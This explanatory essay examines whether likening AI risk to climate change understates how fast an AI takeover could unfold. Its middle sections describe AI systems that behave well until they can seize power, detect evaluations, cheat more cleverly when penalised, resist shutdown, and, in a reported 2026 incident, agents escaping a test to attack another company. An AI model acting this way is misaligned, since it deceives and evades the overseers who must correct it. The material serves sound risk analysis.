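# Does comparing AI risk to climate change make the danger sound too slow?

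## Climate change, sudden takeover and gradual loss of control

People who warn that artificial intelligence (AI) could do grave harm often compare it to climate change. Dahlgren's *Is AI safety the new climate change?* dates the comparison to when the writers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nick Bostrom first drew attention to superintelligent AI, meaning AI that far surpasses human intelligence. The comparison was still being made in 2026, when the summary line of The Star's *The big threat has been climate change. Now comes AI* described both threats as human-caused and frightening.

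Critics worry that the comparison makes the danger from AI sound too slow. Most people think of climate change as damage that builds over decades, in plain view, while society adjusts. Some of the people most worried about AI expect humans to lose control of it within months or even hours. Other writers, no less worried, think that a gradual loss of control is more likely and that climate change is a fair model for it.

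Suppose a listener who knows little about AI hears someone on the radio say that AI risk is like climate change. She will probably imagine harm that grows slowly, like hotter summers, and that society partly prevents through summits and targets and partly adapts to with measures like sea walls. The speaker may have meant only that governments are bad at cooperating.

### What an analogy carries with it

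An analogy explains something unfamiliar by comparing it to something familiar. The speaker often has only one shared feature in mind, but the listener thinks of the familiar thing as a whole and has to work out which parts apply. The sentence "AI is like climate change" doesn't specify them.

Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, ran into this problem when he argued that the harms AI does today are no reason to dismiss larger harms later. He said it would be silly to claim that because climate change feeds hurricanes and wildfires now, nobody need worry about famine in 2100. A reader named Eugene Norman objected in a comment that Alexander reprinted in *Highlights From The Comments On Acemoglu And AI*. Norman wrote that later climate change is the present kind accelerated, whereas nothing guarantees that narrow AI (systems built for particular tasks) leads to superintelligence.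 Alexander was using the comparison to show that present harm does not rule out worse harm later, but Norman was responding to a different feature of climate change, that its early stage grows into its late stage.

People can just as easily assume that AI risk shares other features of climate change. A climate campaigner's essay, *Notes from the other existential risk*, points out that climate change has billions of emitters, while advanced AI has a handful of leading laboratories and perhaps a dozen or two states that matter. A listener who assumes that AI risk also has billions of contributors will conclude that everyone is at fault and that nobody in particular can stop it. People who doubt warnings about climate change can also extend that doubt to AI. Robson, in *Artificial insinuations*, thinks that journalists have exaggerated the climate crisis, and he takes the comparison as a reason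 to distrust the warnings about AI as well.

The choice of comparison can also affect how quickly a listener expects the danger to unfold. In May 2023 hundreds of AI researchers and executives signed a one-sentence statement that put the risk of extinction from AI beside pandemics and nuclear war. *Today's AI Threat*, published by CISAC, a security research centre at Stanford University, objects that nuclear war brings to mind sudden and extreme effects. It proposes nuclear winter, the years of cold that could follow such a war, as a closer match.

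None of these comparisons is evidence about AI. Some writers compare training an AI to human evolution to explain how a system could end up with goals its designers never intended. *Against most AI risk analogies* argues that this comparison is a fair way to show that such an outcome is logically possible, but a poor way to show that it is plausible. Similarly, the greenhouse effect can illustrate how harm might build up slowly, but it gives no reason to think that harm from AI will build up that way.

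### What speakers usually mean by it

People who compare AI risk to climate change often point out that in both cases experts warn of the harm before it is obvious, no country can solve the problem alone, and the firms that cause the problem profit from it.

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, has used the comparison to warn about countries failing to act together. *Treat risks of AI as seriously as climate crisis* (Milmo, 2023) reports that, shortly before a British summit on AI safety, he called for the world to take AI risk as seriously as climate change. He suggested that oversight could start with a body like the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which assesses climate science for governments. In OODA Loop's *AI risk must be treated as seriously as climate crisis*, he explains that the international community took too long to coordinate its response to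 warming, and says, "We can't afford the same delay with AI." In February 2025, at a summit in Paris where the United States and Britain refused to sign a communiqué on AI safety, he said, "Just look at climate. There seems to be less cooperation" (Axios, *Google's Hassabis warns of AI race's hazards*, 2025). In these remarks, he was comparing how slowly governments respond. He did not claim that AI itself would do its damage slowly, and the dangers he listed in 2023 included bioweapons and superintelligent systems.

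Writers have compared AI firms to oil firms to make two different complaints. In *AI Risk Skepticism*, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy (2021) recalled that oil companies dismissed the link between fossil fuels and warming "despite knowing better", and argued that people who earn their living from AI have a similar motive to play down its dangers. A climate reporter in The New Republic's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Wants Us to Think He's Building a God* distrusts AI firms because they talk so much about the danger. The reporter notes that Shell, Saudi Aramco and other producers declared their support for a global agreement before the Paris climate talks of 2015, and the industry went on lobbying against laws it disliked. The reporter writes that Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, sounds "eerily familiar" to someone who watched that happen.

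Exxon is the usual precedent for early warning by experts. The journalist Robinson Meyer opened an article for the climate news site Heatmap with it, in a passage that Robson quotes to attack. Exxon's scientists concluded around 1980 that growing use of fossil fuels could have catastrophic effects, and one said humanity had five to ten years before hard choices might become critical. The company later chose to cast doubt on the science. Meyer invites readers to see an AI company in the same position.

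Some speakers compare AI risk to climate change on other grounds. Second Thoughts' *To Address AI Risks, Draw Lessons From Climate Change* compares how a single cause drives many harms: greenhouse gases drive heat waves, drought and rising seas, and growing AI capability drives misinformation, job loss and the possibility of machines turning on people. The Ethics Centre, an Australian organisation, compares the responses, which it considers inadequate for climate change and almost nonexistent for loss of control over AI. Dahlgren compares the points of no return. In the climate, this is a tipping point, a threshold past which a small further push causes a large change that is often hard to reverse, and in AI it is the moment when systems start to improve themselves. The comparison can therefore suggest sudden change as well as slow change, if the speaker explains which part of the climate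 they mean.

### Sudden takeover, gradual disempowerment and existential catastrophe

An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or a permanent and drastic loss of what humanity could have become. Philosophers also apply the term to a permanent collapse of civilisation or a dystopia with no way out, as Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) note in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*. Their paper uses it only for extinction because the public debate mostly does. The wider sense is more useful for the climate comparison, since people could lose all say over their future and still be alive.

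In a sudden takeover, AI systems seize control from humans within hours to months, which leaves little or no time to correct course. Swoboda and colleagues lay out the usual reasoning behind such scenarios:

1. People find it hard to specify exactly what they want an AI to do, so its goals may differ from theirs.
2. Almost any goal gives an AI reason to keep itself running and to acquire resources.
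3. An AI that can improve its own intelligence may do so repeatedly, each round making the next one easier, and pass human ability in a short time.
4. When people notice the mismatch and try to shut the system down or change its goals, it resists.
5. By then it can anticipate their moves, and they cannot regain control.

The word "sudden" describes how long a takeover takes once it begins, not when it will begin, and news coverage easily blurs the two. Associated Press' *New Warnings About the Risks of AI to Humanity* (2026) reports Amodei's caution that a swarm of AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) might be able to take over the internet in six months to a year. This most naturally means that such a swarm could exist by then, which leaves open whether the takeover itself would take hours or months.

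In gradual disempowerment, humans lose influence over the economy, culture and the state step by step as AI replaces them, without any AI needing to seize power. The term comes from *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit and colleagues, 2025). *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes "decisive" risk, one abrupt event, from "accumulative" risk, many smaller harms that build up until a trigger brings collapse. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) treats these gradual scenarios as a recent alternative to the conventional accounts of AI rapidly seizing power, but the idea is older. Kulveit and colleagues quote Bostrom in 2002 on a "whimper" in which evolutionary development erodes human values over a long time.

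A slow scenario is not necessarily one of gradual disempowerment. The Society of Environmental Journalists' summary *AI Could Possibly End Humanity. How Are Humans Supposed to Process That?* (2026) describes a bioweapon attack or a drone war alongside a slower route, in which AI hoards the world's resources and deprives people of food, housing and medicine. The hoarding takes longer, but it is still a takeover by AI. Seth Baum, who directs the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, described a mixed case to the journalist Chico Harlan in the Arabic newspaper *Asharq Al-Awsat*, in which people automate more and more processes until the whole system is automated, and then something in it goes wrong. That failure may be sudden even though the build-up is gradual.

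### Speed and discontinuity

A discontinuity is a jump that breaks the earlier trend. The absence of one does not mean there is enough time to respond, though people often assume it does.

A car at 90 kilometres an hour covers 25 metres every second. If a deer steps out 30 metres ahead, the car reaches it in 1.2 seconds, before a driver who needs 1.5 seconds to react has touched the brake. The car moves continuously and at a steady speed, but the driver still can't brake in time, because that depends on the car's speed relative to her reaction time.

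The best-known numerical version of the climate comparison, Yampolskiy's, has the same structure. He likens a "soft takeoff", in which AI climbs to superintelligence over years, to climate change of a few degrees over a century. A "hard takeoff", in which AI gets there very quickly, would be like the planet warming by 100 degrees in a week. He offers the figure as an image, with no calculation behind it. Taken literally, it is about 0.6 degrees an hour, some 170,000 times the pace of three degrees a century. Even then, a thermometer could record the warming as a smooth curve.

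Growth that feeds on itself makes the mistake easier because each step is proportional to the last, so the early steps look small. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a legal paper on the duty of states to regulate AI, suggests that much of the public's calm about AI comes from not understanding what exponential growth implies. It also concedes that AI progress might run into diminishing returns and stop.

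A sudden change need not be dangerous. Sweden switched from driving on the left to driving on the right on a single morning in September 1967, after preparing for four years.

### Four things that "gradual" can mean

Someone who calls a danger gradual may be making any of four claims, and the listener tends to hear all of them together.

- Pace is how long the harm takes from its beginning to its worst.
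- Warning is whether people can see signs of the danger while they could still act on them. A clear case is a warning shot, a harmful but survivable event that shows a larger danger before it arrives. According to *Notes from the other existential risk*, many people took the Hugging Face incident of 2026, in which AI agents under test at OpenAI broke into another company's systems, as one.
- Room to adapt is what people can do to limit the damage once it is under way, such as building sea walls or retraining workers.
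- Reversibility is whether they can undo the result afterwards.

The table gives rough scores for the popular image of climate change and the two AI scenarios on each property, based on the definitions above.

| | Popular image of climate change | Sudden takeover | Gradual disempowerment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pace | Decades | Hours to months | Years to decades |
| Warning | Plenty: measurements, then visible disasters | Perhaps warning shots beforehand, little once it starts | Many small signs, each easy to take for ordinary change |
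| Room to adapt | Large | Almost none | Large at first, then shrinking as people lose the jobs and institutions through which they would respond |
| Reversibility | Partial: cutting emissions still helps | None in practice | Good early on, perhaps none by the end |

Climate change and gradual disempowerment are alike in the first row of the table but differ in later rows. A listener who takes "slow" to mean the problem can be fixed later is wrong about gradual disempowerment as well as sudden takeover.

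The climate column summarizes how people picture climate change, but they don't all picture it the same way. *Notes from the other existential risk* describes how the target of limiting warming to 1.5°C became a cliff edge in many people's minds, although the science pointed to many separate thresholds, some unfolding over a decade and some over thousands of years. Those people already think of the climate as something that can be lost suddenly.

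### Four positions and three questions

Four positions on the comparison follow from all this.

- The comparison undersells the danger, because AI could escape control far faster than the planet warms and people who expect a slow crisis will prepare for the wrong one; Yampolskiy is the clearest example.
- The slow picture is accurate and is itself alarming, because small losses can add up to a catastrophe that nobody can undo, as Kasirzadeh and Kulveit and colleagues hold.
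- The harm will be gradual and society can manage it, as Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor hold in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, where AI is a tool that spreads slowly and needs no drastic policy, and as Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* holds on the ground that new risks usually resemble old ones.
- The comparison itself is the trouble, and speakers should either spell out which feature they mean or choose another, a view close to that of *Against most AI risk analogies*.

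The oldest of the disputes is about how fast humans could lose control, and with what warning. *Why They Disagree* (2025) catalogues 143 "mechanisms" in the debate about existential risk from AI. Each is a line of reasoning that may combine several speakers' arguments. It lists some of them under the question of how quickly decisive capability could emerge. On the sceptical side, it records the claims that people will build advanced AI in gradual, guided steps and that physical limits would hold back a fast takeover.

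A slow danger gives people time to respond, but they might not use it. Narayanan and Kapoor could agree with Kulveit and colleagues about the pace of events and still expect the opposite outcome. Narayanan and Kapoor trust institutions to correct course along the way, while Kulveit and colleagues expect those institutions to weaken as AI takes over the work they needed humans to do.

The objection that comparing AI risk to climate change makes the danger sound too slow assumes that listeners come away expecting it to unfold over decades. That assumption about audiences needs its own evidence.

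## The case that the climate comparison undersells sudden takeover

The objection mixes claims about listeners with claims about AI, and someone can accept either kind while rejecting the other. In numbered steps, each marked with what it is about, it goes like this:

1. Listeners picture the harm from climate change as slow, visible and survivable (audiences).
2. When they hear that AI risk is like climate change, they transfer that picture to AI (audiences).
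3. A takeover by AI could be fast, hidden until it starts, and final (AI).
4. People who expect a slow, visible and survivable harm prefer to wait and adapt as the damage appears (audiences).
5. Waiting and adapting fails against a takeover that is fast, hidden and final (AI).
6. So the comparison steers listeners towards a response that would fail (conclusion).

Few writers have objected to the comparison in print on grounds of speed, so these steps are a reconstruction. The two writers who come closest both use the comparison. Yampolskiy adapts it to a fast takeoff by imagining a planet that warms by 100 degrees in a week. *Notes from the other existential risk*, by a campaigner, says that some risks from AI "may move a lot faster" than the long-term effects of climate change, which leaves people in AI safety less time to learn from their own mistakes. Both writers compare the speed of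 the two dangers, but neither offers evidence about what audiences take away from the comparison.

The weakest of the claims about listeners is that those who expect slow harm will want to wait. The same campaigner recalls that climate activists for years treated adaptation as close to a dirty word. In 1992 Al Gore called the belief in it "an arrogant faith in our ability to react in time". A listener who knows climate change from people like Gore may conclude that governments should stop the harm at its source, which for AI would mean limiting the construction of more powerful systems. The objection applies better to a listener who thinks of climate change as something politicians discuss while life goes on.

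The effect of the climate comparison also depends on what the listener already believed. Someone who thought of AI takeover as fiction may become more worried, even if still less worried than the speaker. The comparison does more harm with a listener who already took the danger seriously, such as an official deciding how soon a safety law must be ready.

People who warn about AI disagree about how blunt they should be. Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* describes one camp that prefers moderate, cautious language because it keeps academics, companies and governments willing to listen, and another that thinks the public is tired of caution and might respond to a clear and alarming case. Each camp thinks the message it sincerely believes is also the most persuasive, which is a reason to distrust both hunches until somebody tests them.

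### Why a takeover could be sudden

Far more has been written in support of the claims about AI. Paul Christiano, who helped invent the technique of training chatbots on human feedback and now sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, set out one version in the Hinton Lectures, given over three nights in Toronto in November 2026. He opened by saying there is a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. He defines a takeover as a situation in which AI systems pursue goals and decide what happens on Earth, as humans do today, and anyone who tried to stop them, including Donald Trump, would have as little effect as one person trying to stop the US military. His definition doesn't specify how long a takeover would take to unfold.

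Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make a bleaker case in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), a book for general readers. Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which also put together an online supplement that answers objections chapter by chapter.

Their arguments overlap with Christiano's, and together they give four reasons why control could go quickly and for good.

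### AI that speeds up AI research

AI companies want AI to do the research their engineers do now. If they succeed, AI will be improving AI, which researchers call recursive self-improvement.

Whether AI that does AI research produces an explosion or a steady climb depends on how quickly the research gets harder. Suppose that AI's research ability takes 12 months to double, and that each doubling halves the time a given amount of research takes. If each doubling needs the same amount of research, the second takes six months, the third three months and the fourth six weeks, and the entire infinite series fits within two years. If each doubling needs twice as much research as the one before, the greater speed only offsets the extra work, and every doubling takes 12 months. If each needs more than twice as much, each doubling takes longer than the last.

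According to Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026), Christiano now puts the probability of sustained acceleration at about two thirds, up from 50% two months before the lectures, though he has little confidence in the data behind this estimate. He reasons partly from mathematics, where he says AI produced more advances in October 2026 than the previous decade had, and he argues that machine learning is a similar kind of work. BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026) also reports his concessions that machine learning is messier than mathematics and is held back more by a shortage of computing power, which means that even an AI that thinks ten times faster has to wait for its experiments to run.

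If the acceleration does come, there will be less time for a political response. *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026) reports a scenario from the lectures in which AI goes from fairly moderate effects to "superhuman" in a few months. Paul Christiano told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the world could get ten years of AI progress in one, according to thezvi's summary in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*. At that rate, a law that took two years to pass would come into force after twenty years' worth of AI progress.

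A sudden takeover does not require a discontinuity in AI progress. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* traces the takeoff debate to 2008, when the economist Robin Hanson argued that AI would develop over decades or centuries, like the Industrial Revolution, and Yudkowsky disagreed. Christiano later became the best-known defender of a gradual takeoff. His essay on the subject, which he and Yudkowsky went on to debate at length, includes the heading "Slower takeoff means faster progress". The two disagreed mainly about the period before superintelligence arrives, and even Christiano now talks about months.

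Some people expect a sudden jump in AI capabilities. *Foom & Doom 1* proposes that a new kind of AI, different from today's language models, could go from seeming irrelevant to superintelligence with between zero and 30 person-years of research. *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid progress, allows millions of person-years for the same gap. If the smaller figure is right, takeoff would be extremely sharp even without recursive self-improvement, and nobody would have used the system beforehand, so there would be no early accidents to learn from. This version of the argument is the least like climate change, and *Foom & Doom 1* admits that the belief behind it is unusual. A commenter on *Foom & Doom 1* replied that even a new kind of AI would probably take a reasonable time to pass through the human range, and would first become useful on very large computers. The commenter expects that someone with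 a much bigger cluster would have a system that automates large parts of AI research more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming machine.

### Many copies of one system

A company that has trained one capable AI system can run as many copies as its chips allow, while a government that wants a thousand more human experts has to find them or spend years teaching them. According to BetaKit, Christiano told his Toronto audience that if progress since 2018 is any guide, in four years the world could have billions of AI systems that outperform the best humans at everything and think far faster.

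Copies of an AI shorten a takeover because they remove most of the slow steps in a human conspiracy. They don't need to be recruited or trained, one copy can send a plan to all the others in a message, and they can act in many places in the same hour. In the Hugging Face incident of July 2026, about 700 of some 1,200 agents joined the attack and divided the work among themselves, according to Fakti.bg's *Paul Christiano*. Christiano's interpretation, according to the introduction to the published lectures, is that the agents followed almost the same path that a takeover attempt would, but did not come to see humans as obstacles and had no ambition to take over completely.

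Those are two large omissions. Agents that cooperate to pass a test show that they can coordinate, not that they want power. The incident makes a fast, large-scale joint attack easier to believe, but it doesn't show whether AI systems will want to carry one out.

### Good behaviour until it can win

An AI system might have goals that its makers would correct if they knew about them. While the system is weak, revealing those goals would get it retrained or shut down, so it does better by behaving well. A system that shares its makers' goals also behaves well, so testing a system while it is weak doesn't tell the makers which kind they have.

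Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate this with a co-worker called Bob, in a passage of the supplement that readers quote at length under *A non review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. If you were thinking of making Bob dictator of your country, you could first make him mock dictator of your town to see whether he abuses his power. But the townspeople are watching and can still beat him up, so his good conduct there is weak evidence of what he would do with an army. The passage also uses space probes as a comparison, but does not mention the climate.

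Christiano adds that present systems can detect when someone is testing them and adjust their behaviour to what the evaluator seems to want, as Gibbs reports. Christiano also notes that when developers penalise cheating, the systems sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly instead of stopping. Both observations make clean test results less reassuring, though neither shows that any current system is waiting for a chance to seize power.

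An alignment researcher in the *A non review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* discussion thinks the story of Bob leaves out most of what will happen, which is a long series of Bobs who start as interns and become junior workers, managers and perhaps mayors. Every one of them would have to hide its intentions perfectly throughout, while still making mistakes at everything else. The researcher expects failures that grow in size. Things might still end badly for humanity if it explains each failure away, but it would then have "had many shots and missed them all".

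Other commenters replied that developers can learn from every early failure and improve their monitoring each time, but still not know whether it would work on a system that really could take over. They can't test this because nobody can convincingly fake that opportunity. One commenter granted that a system with only a 10% chance of success might try anyway if it expected stronger rivals to come after it. Such an attempt would be a warning shot, and the possibility of one is a good reason to doubt that a takeover must stay hidden until the end.

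The researcher's objection is strong if AI improves in jumps. CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, says in its textbook that continuous progress, however fast, follows predictable patterns, which gives people more warning and makes regulation easier. The claim that a takeover could be hidden until it starts is therefore weaker than the claim that it could be fast.

### No second attempt

Yudkowsky and Soares say that the central difficulty with superintelligent AI is the gap between a "before", when an AI is too weak to kill everyone or to resist correction, and an "after", when it "must never try to kill us, because it would succeed". Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, calls this a "one-strike-and-you're-out" kind of science in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his review of the book. Engineers usually learn from failures, as when they study the wreck of a test plane to build a better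 one, but this kind of failure would kill the people who could have learned from it.

Christiano argues that switching off an AI system that was trying to escape control could be hard, for reasons more political than technical. The system could recruit human allies and set people with conflicting aims against each other. If a government then moved to shut it down, an ordinary person might be unable to tell whether the problem was the AI, a government abusing AI or a company abusing AI. By then businesses and armies would also rely on such systems, and none would want to give theirs up while competitors kept them.

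He also worries about theft. Suppose a laboratory finds that its newest model is dangerous and wants to stop. If a rival state has stolen the model, the laboratory is in a close race with a competitor that may be less careful, and stopping becomes much harder.

Each of these steps could fail. thezvi, who largely agrees with Christiano, lists several ways a larger version of the Hugging Face incident might end better. The AI might get its high score and care about nothing further, it might hold back because of the risks, or people might notice before the damage was irreversible or too expensive to undo. According to Lawfare's review of the book, Yudkowsky and Soares leave three questions open: how hard it is to give AI the right goals, whether an AI with the wrong goals would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before the first superhuman system exists. The objection to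 the climate comparison still holds despite this uncertainty, because it requires only that a takeover *could* be fast and final, but how much it matters depends on how likely such a takeover is.

### The odds Christiano gives

Christiano told his audience that he has no quantitative model and no set of similar past events to count, so any number is somebody's subjective opinion. He has given several numbers, which are easy to confuse because each applies under a different condition.

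| Event | Estimate | When and on what condition |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic loss of control within one year | 4% | September 2026, a personal judgement |
| Catastrophic loss of control within three years | 15% | September 2026, a personal judgement |
| Takeover within the next year | Nearer 10% than 1% | November 2026; significantly more than 10% if developers go at full speed without precautions |
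| Superintelligence within one year | About one third | November 2026, if development does not slow |
| Takeover at some point | Roughly a coin flip | November 2026, if people build AI in the fastest and easiest way |

Infobae, citing Gizmodo, reports the September figures, and Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, gives the one-year November figures. If "catastrophic loss of control" and "takeover" mean about the same thing, his one-year estimate more than doubled in two months. A reader could take that as a sign that the evidence is changing quickly or that it only loosely constrains the estimate.

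Others also leave out his conditions when they repeat his claims. Wells (2026), in *Driverless*, applies the coin flip to the next three years, although Christiano gave no date for it. The article's subheading also attributes to him the claim that AI will probably kill most of us. He actually said that an AI accident is the most likely cause of death for most people in the room. The most likely of many causes can still have a probability well below 50%.

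Even the lowest of these numbers is high for an event that nobody can reverse. A 4% chance of losing control within a year is one in 25, and few people would board a plane with those odds of crashing. But a reader who thinks the true figure is one in 100,000 will see little wrong with a comparison that makes the danger sound slow.

### Why waiting would fail

Waiting usually means holding back costly measures until something goes visibly wrong, and then acting firmly. This works only if there is a warning, people recognise it, and enough time remains to act.

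*Preparing for a warning shot* describes an older view, which it associates with Yudkowsky and Bostrom, that all the work must be done in advance because the outcome is already decided by the time evidence arrives. The post argues that this view is weaker now that AI is developing unevenly and perhaps more slowly, so it recommends planning for ambiguous warnings. Although it disagrees with the older view about whether warnings will come, it also recommends starting preparation before they do.

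It is harder to agree that an AI incident is a warning than that a town has flooded. A reader's comment under *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry* quotes the writer Gwern, who observes that a warning shot is "a conclusion, not a fact or observation". One person sees proof of danger where another sees a minor bug that is easy to patch.

Time would also be short for problems other than takeover. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* considers AI that drives a century of technological progress in a few years and brings new weapons, AI-enabled autocracies and other problems in quick succession. Human institutions are not built for that pace, and the paper concludes that they would have no time for "slow trial and error". It allows that some problems can wait until a trustworthy superintelligence can help with them, but the risk of losing control of the superintelligence has to be addressed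 before then.

Christiano compares the ability to slow AI down to a car's brakes. He thinks companies and governments may already be going too fast for the brakes they have, and should slow down now until they have better ones. In practice, that means "not training GPT-7" while they build up security and oversight, rather than waiting for something to go wrong first.

### "Real, but not existential"

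In a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Barak Gila, a software engineer, draws the conclusion that critics of the comparison fear. He offers a layman's argument that AI risk is like climate change, "real, but not existential". He grants that autonomous agents will exist within a few years, that they will not be aligned (their makers will be unable to tell them precisely what to want), and that businesses and armies will use them heavily, but he says there is nothing wrong with any of this.

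His confidence rests on a series of safeguards, and most of them assume a danger that stays put while people deal with it.

- Developers should keep a model off the internet while they train and test it. This works as long as the isolation holds, and the agents in the Hugging Face incident got out of a test.
- Humans should stay in the loop until there is overwhelming evidence of safety, as with five years of trials for driverless cars. A car has no reason to drive well for five years and then change its behaviour, whereas an AI that behaves well until it can win would pass the trial.
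- Companies should not release a model that turns out to have very dangerous abilities. That helps against people who would misuse it, but less against thieves, or against a model that causes harm inside the company.
- If an AI gets control of something and starts doing bad things, the military should destroy it. This presupposes that the AI is in one known place and that everyone agrees it is the culprit. Gila adds that the US military should therefore be slow to adopt autonomous AI, having just predicted that armies will use it heavily.

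He also answers the fear that AI will trick people into voting for demagogues by saying that voters already elect them. His last point is that "some likelihoods round to zero", and that anyone who puts the chance of AI killing everyone by 2035 below 5% should stop worrying about it until 2030. But with eight billion people alive, a 5% chance of killing everyone equals 400 million deaths on average, which is too many to round to zero. He reasonably points out that people who think the risk is higher can work on it in the meantime. But he advises everyone else to wait until 2030, which is too late if Christiano is even roughly right about the next three years.

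The post is still weak evidence for the objection. It is a single case, and forum readers gave it a score of minus seven and no comments, so it doesn't show how common the inference is. Gila also makes the comparison himself, so the post doesn't show how it affects people who hear it. He mentions the climate only in the sentence that announces his thesis, and none of his safeguards depends on it. He may well have decided first that AI is manageable, then chosen climate change as an example of a serious but survivable problem. Supporting the objection would require evidence that the comparison leads people to believe they can wait.

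### If the speaker only means cooperation

Many speakers would say this argument misses their point. Hassabis, for example, was comparing how slowly governments cooperate, so it would be unfair to read him as claiming anything about how fast AI does its damage.

The reply defends the speaker well, but it doesn't establish how the audience will understand the comparison. Even the narrow comparison suggests how long cooperation may take. The Copenhagen climate summit collapsed in 2009, and countries tried again in Paris six years later. The delay did harm, but an agreement in 2015 could still prevent much of the later warming. An AI agreement delayed by six years might come after a takeover. Christiano thinks one of the most likely routes to disaster is a version of this in which the United States decides that it is unsafe to go on, but an adversary already has the crucial technology, so the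 United States can no longer prevent the disaster by stopping alone.

A speaker who knows this can say so in a few words, as Hassabis did with his warning about delay.

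## The case that the slow climate picture fits AI

Some people who are as worried about AI as Christiano think the slow picture is roughly right, and alarming in its own way. One of them, the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, explicitly compares AI risk to climate change.

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* likens harm from AI to the rise in greenhouse gases, where each emission seems minor but together they change the climate, perhaps irreversibly. It then gives nuclear arsenals as a similar case, since each additional weapon slightly raises the danger of a catastrophic war.

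Kasirzadeh is comparing how the danger grows, which is in small steps. She can't be comparing how fast the disasters unfold, because a nuclear war could be over in a day. Toby Ord, a philosopher of existential risk whom she quotes, contrasts the same two examples. He says nuclear weapons carry a small risk of sudden catastrophe, whereas climate change is a continuous process in which some damage is certain. Ord is describing the disaster and Kasirzadeh the build-up to it, so they don't contradict each other. But someone who hears only that AI is like climate change could easily take her to mean that the disaster is slow too.

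### Kasirzadeh's two hypotheses

Kasirzadeh argues that most writing on existential risk from AI assumes the decisive hypothesis, that the catastrophe would be one abrupt event. Ord's definition fits this assumption, since he says a true existential catastrophe must be "the decisive moment of human history". In Kasirzadeh's accumulative hypothesis, smaller harms first wear down society's ability to recover, and the trigger comes later.

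In a decisive scenario, the harm comes from one superintelligent system that reaches into almost everything at once, while in an accumulative scenario it comes from many lesser systems, each of which damages its own part of society and makes the damage elsewhere worse. Kasirzadeh has in mind harms that people usually treat as matters of ethics or social policy, such as disinformation, mass surveillance and job losses. The AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton told CNN in 2023 that concerns of that kind were not "existentially serious" in the way his own were. Kasirzadeh thinks it is a mistake to separate the two, because enough of the lesser harms could lead to an existential catastrophe.

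A gradual rise in demand can lead to the sudden collapse of an electricity grid. For example, a grid might have three power stations that can each supply 100 megawatts and normally supply 60. If one fails, the other two can rise to 90 and keep the lights on. But if demand slowly grows until each station supplies 70, one failure would require the other two to supply 105 each, so they would fail as well. The grid becomes unsafe once each station supplies more than about 67 megawatts, even though everything is still working and nothing has visibly changed.

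Kasirzadeh applies this kind of reasoning to the economy, politics and the military. Her thought experiment, "the perfect storm MISTER", is named after manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and the erosion of trust, economic destabilisation, and rights infringement. It is set in 2040, when fake videos and misinformation have made rational public debate nearly impossible. Automation has eliminated almost 40% of pre-2025 jobs, and the richest 0.1% control over 70% of the world's wealth. Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents at once. The blackouts crash already unstable markets. People who no longer trust the news turn on each other, and governments busy with riots at home fail to cooperate abroad. Regional conflicts grow into wars, and civilisation may not recover.

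Her slow path therefore ends quickly. She also draws both hypotheses on a graph whose time axis has no units and says she isn't predicting when anything will happen, so the build-up could take five years or fifty.

Kasirzadeh doesn't estimate how likely any of this is. She claims only that there is no inherent reason to find it less plausible than the decisive kind. The scenario also doesn't fit her own hypothesis well. She says a modest shock could bring down a sufficiently fragile society, but a coordinated attack on the power grids of three continents is a very large shock that might cause a disaster even in a healthy society.

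She does answer the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity. She says the modern world is so closely connected that a crisis in one region becomes a global one, as COVID-19 did. The pandemic is good evidence that trouble can spread worldwide, but not that the damage would be permanent, because economies and supply chains largely recovered.

### Losing influence without a collapse

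*Gradual Disempowerment* describes a decline that needs no trigger. Jan Kulveit and his co-authors make the argument in six claims, beginning with the claim that the economy, the state and culture give people roughly what they want today, but nothing guarantees that they always will. People keep these systems in line partly on purpose, by voting and choosing what to buy, but the systems also need human work and thought to run. In the United States, about 60% of GDP has gone to labour for over a century, and consumer spending makes up around 70% of GDP. Kulveit and his co-authors think we underrate this dependence because nobody has ever seen an economy or a state without it.

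If AI takes over the work, both kinds of influence weaken, and the systems can drift away from what people want. Some of them already reward harmful results, and AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people do. David Duvenaud, a University of Toronto computer scientist and one of the authors, used clickbait as an example in an interview with the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours. Viewers regret the hours they spend on it and creators know they are making it, but a creator who switches to long educational videos loses views, and would still lose them if every creator had an obedient AI.

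Trouble in one system also spreads to the others, as when a company uses its profits to gain political influence, which it then uses to make more money. If all of the systems drift far enough, people can no longer command resources or affect what happens, and they may end up unable to feed or protect themselves. Kulveit and colleagues count that outcome as an existential catastrophe, and it can happen without any AI disobeying anyone.

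Economists often object to the claim that AI will replace human labour, because the amount of work isn't fixed and people can usually find something worth trading even with a partner who does everything better. Duvenaud accepts this in principle, but says an employer also has to supervise people, wait for them and correct their mistakes. He compares employing people to hiring 12-year-olds, which nobody wants to do even at a dollar an hour. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed him, adds that machines may one day do the work for less than it costs to feed a person. He also grants that mass unemployment could take quite a while, since machines may have to be far better than people before businesses stop hiring people altogether.

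### How a state could stop needing its citizens

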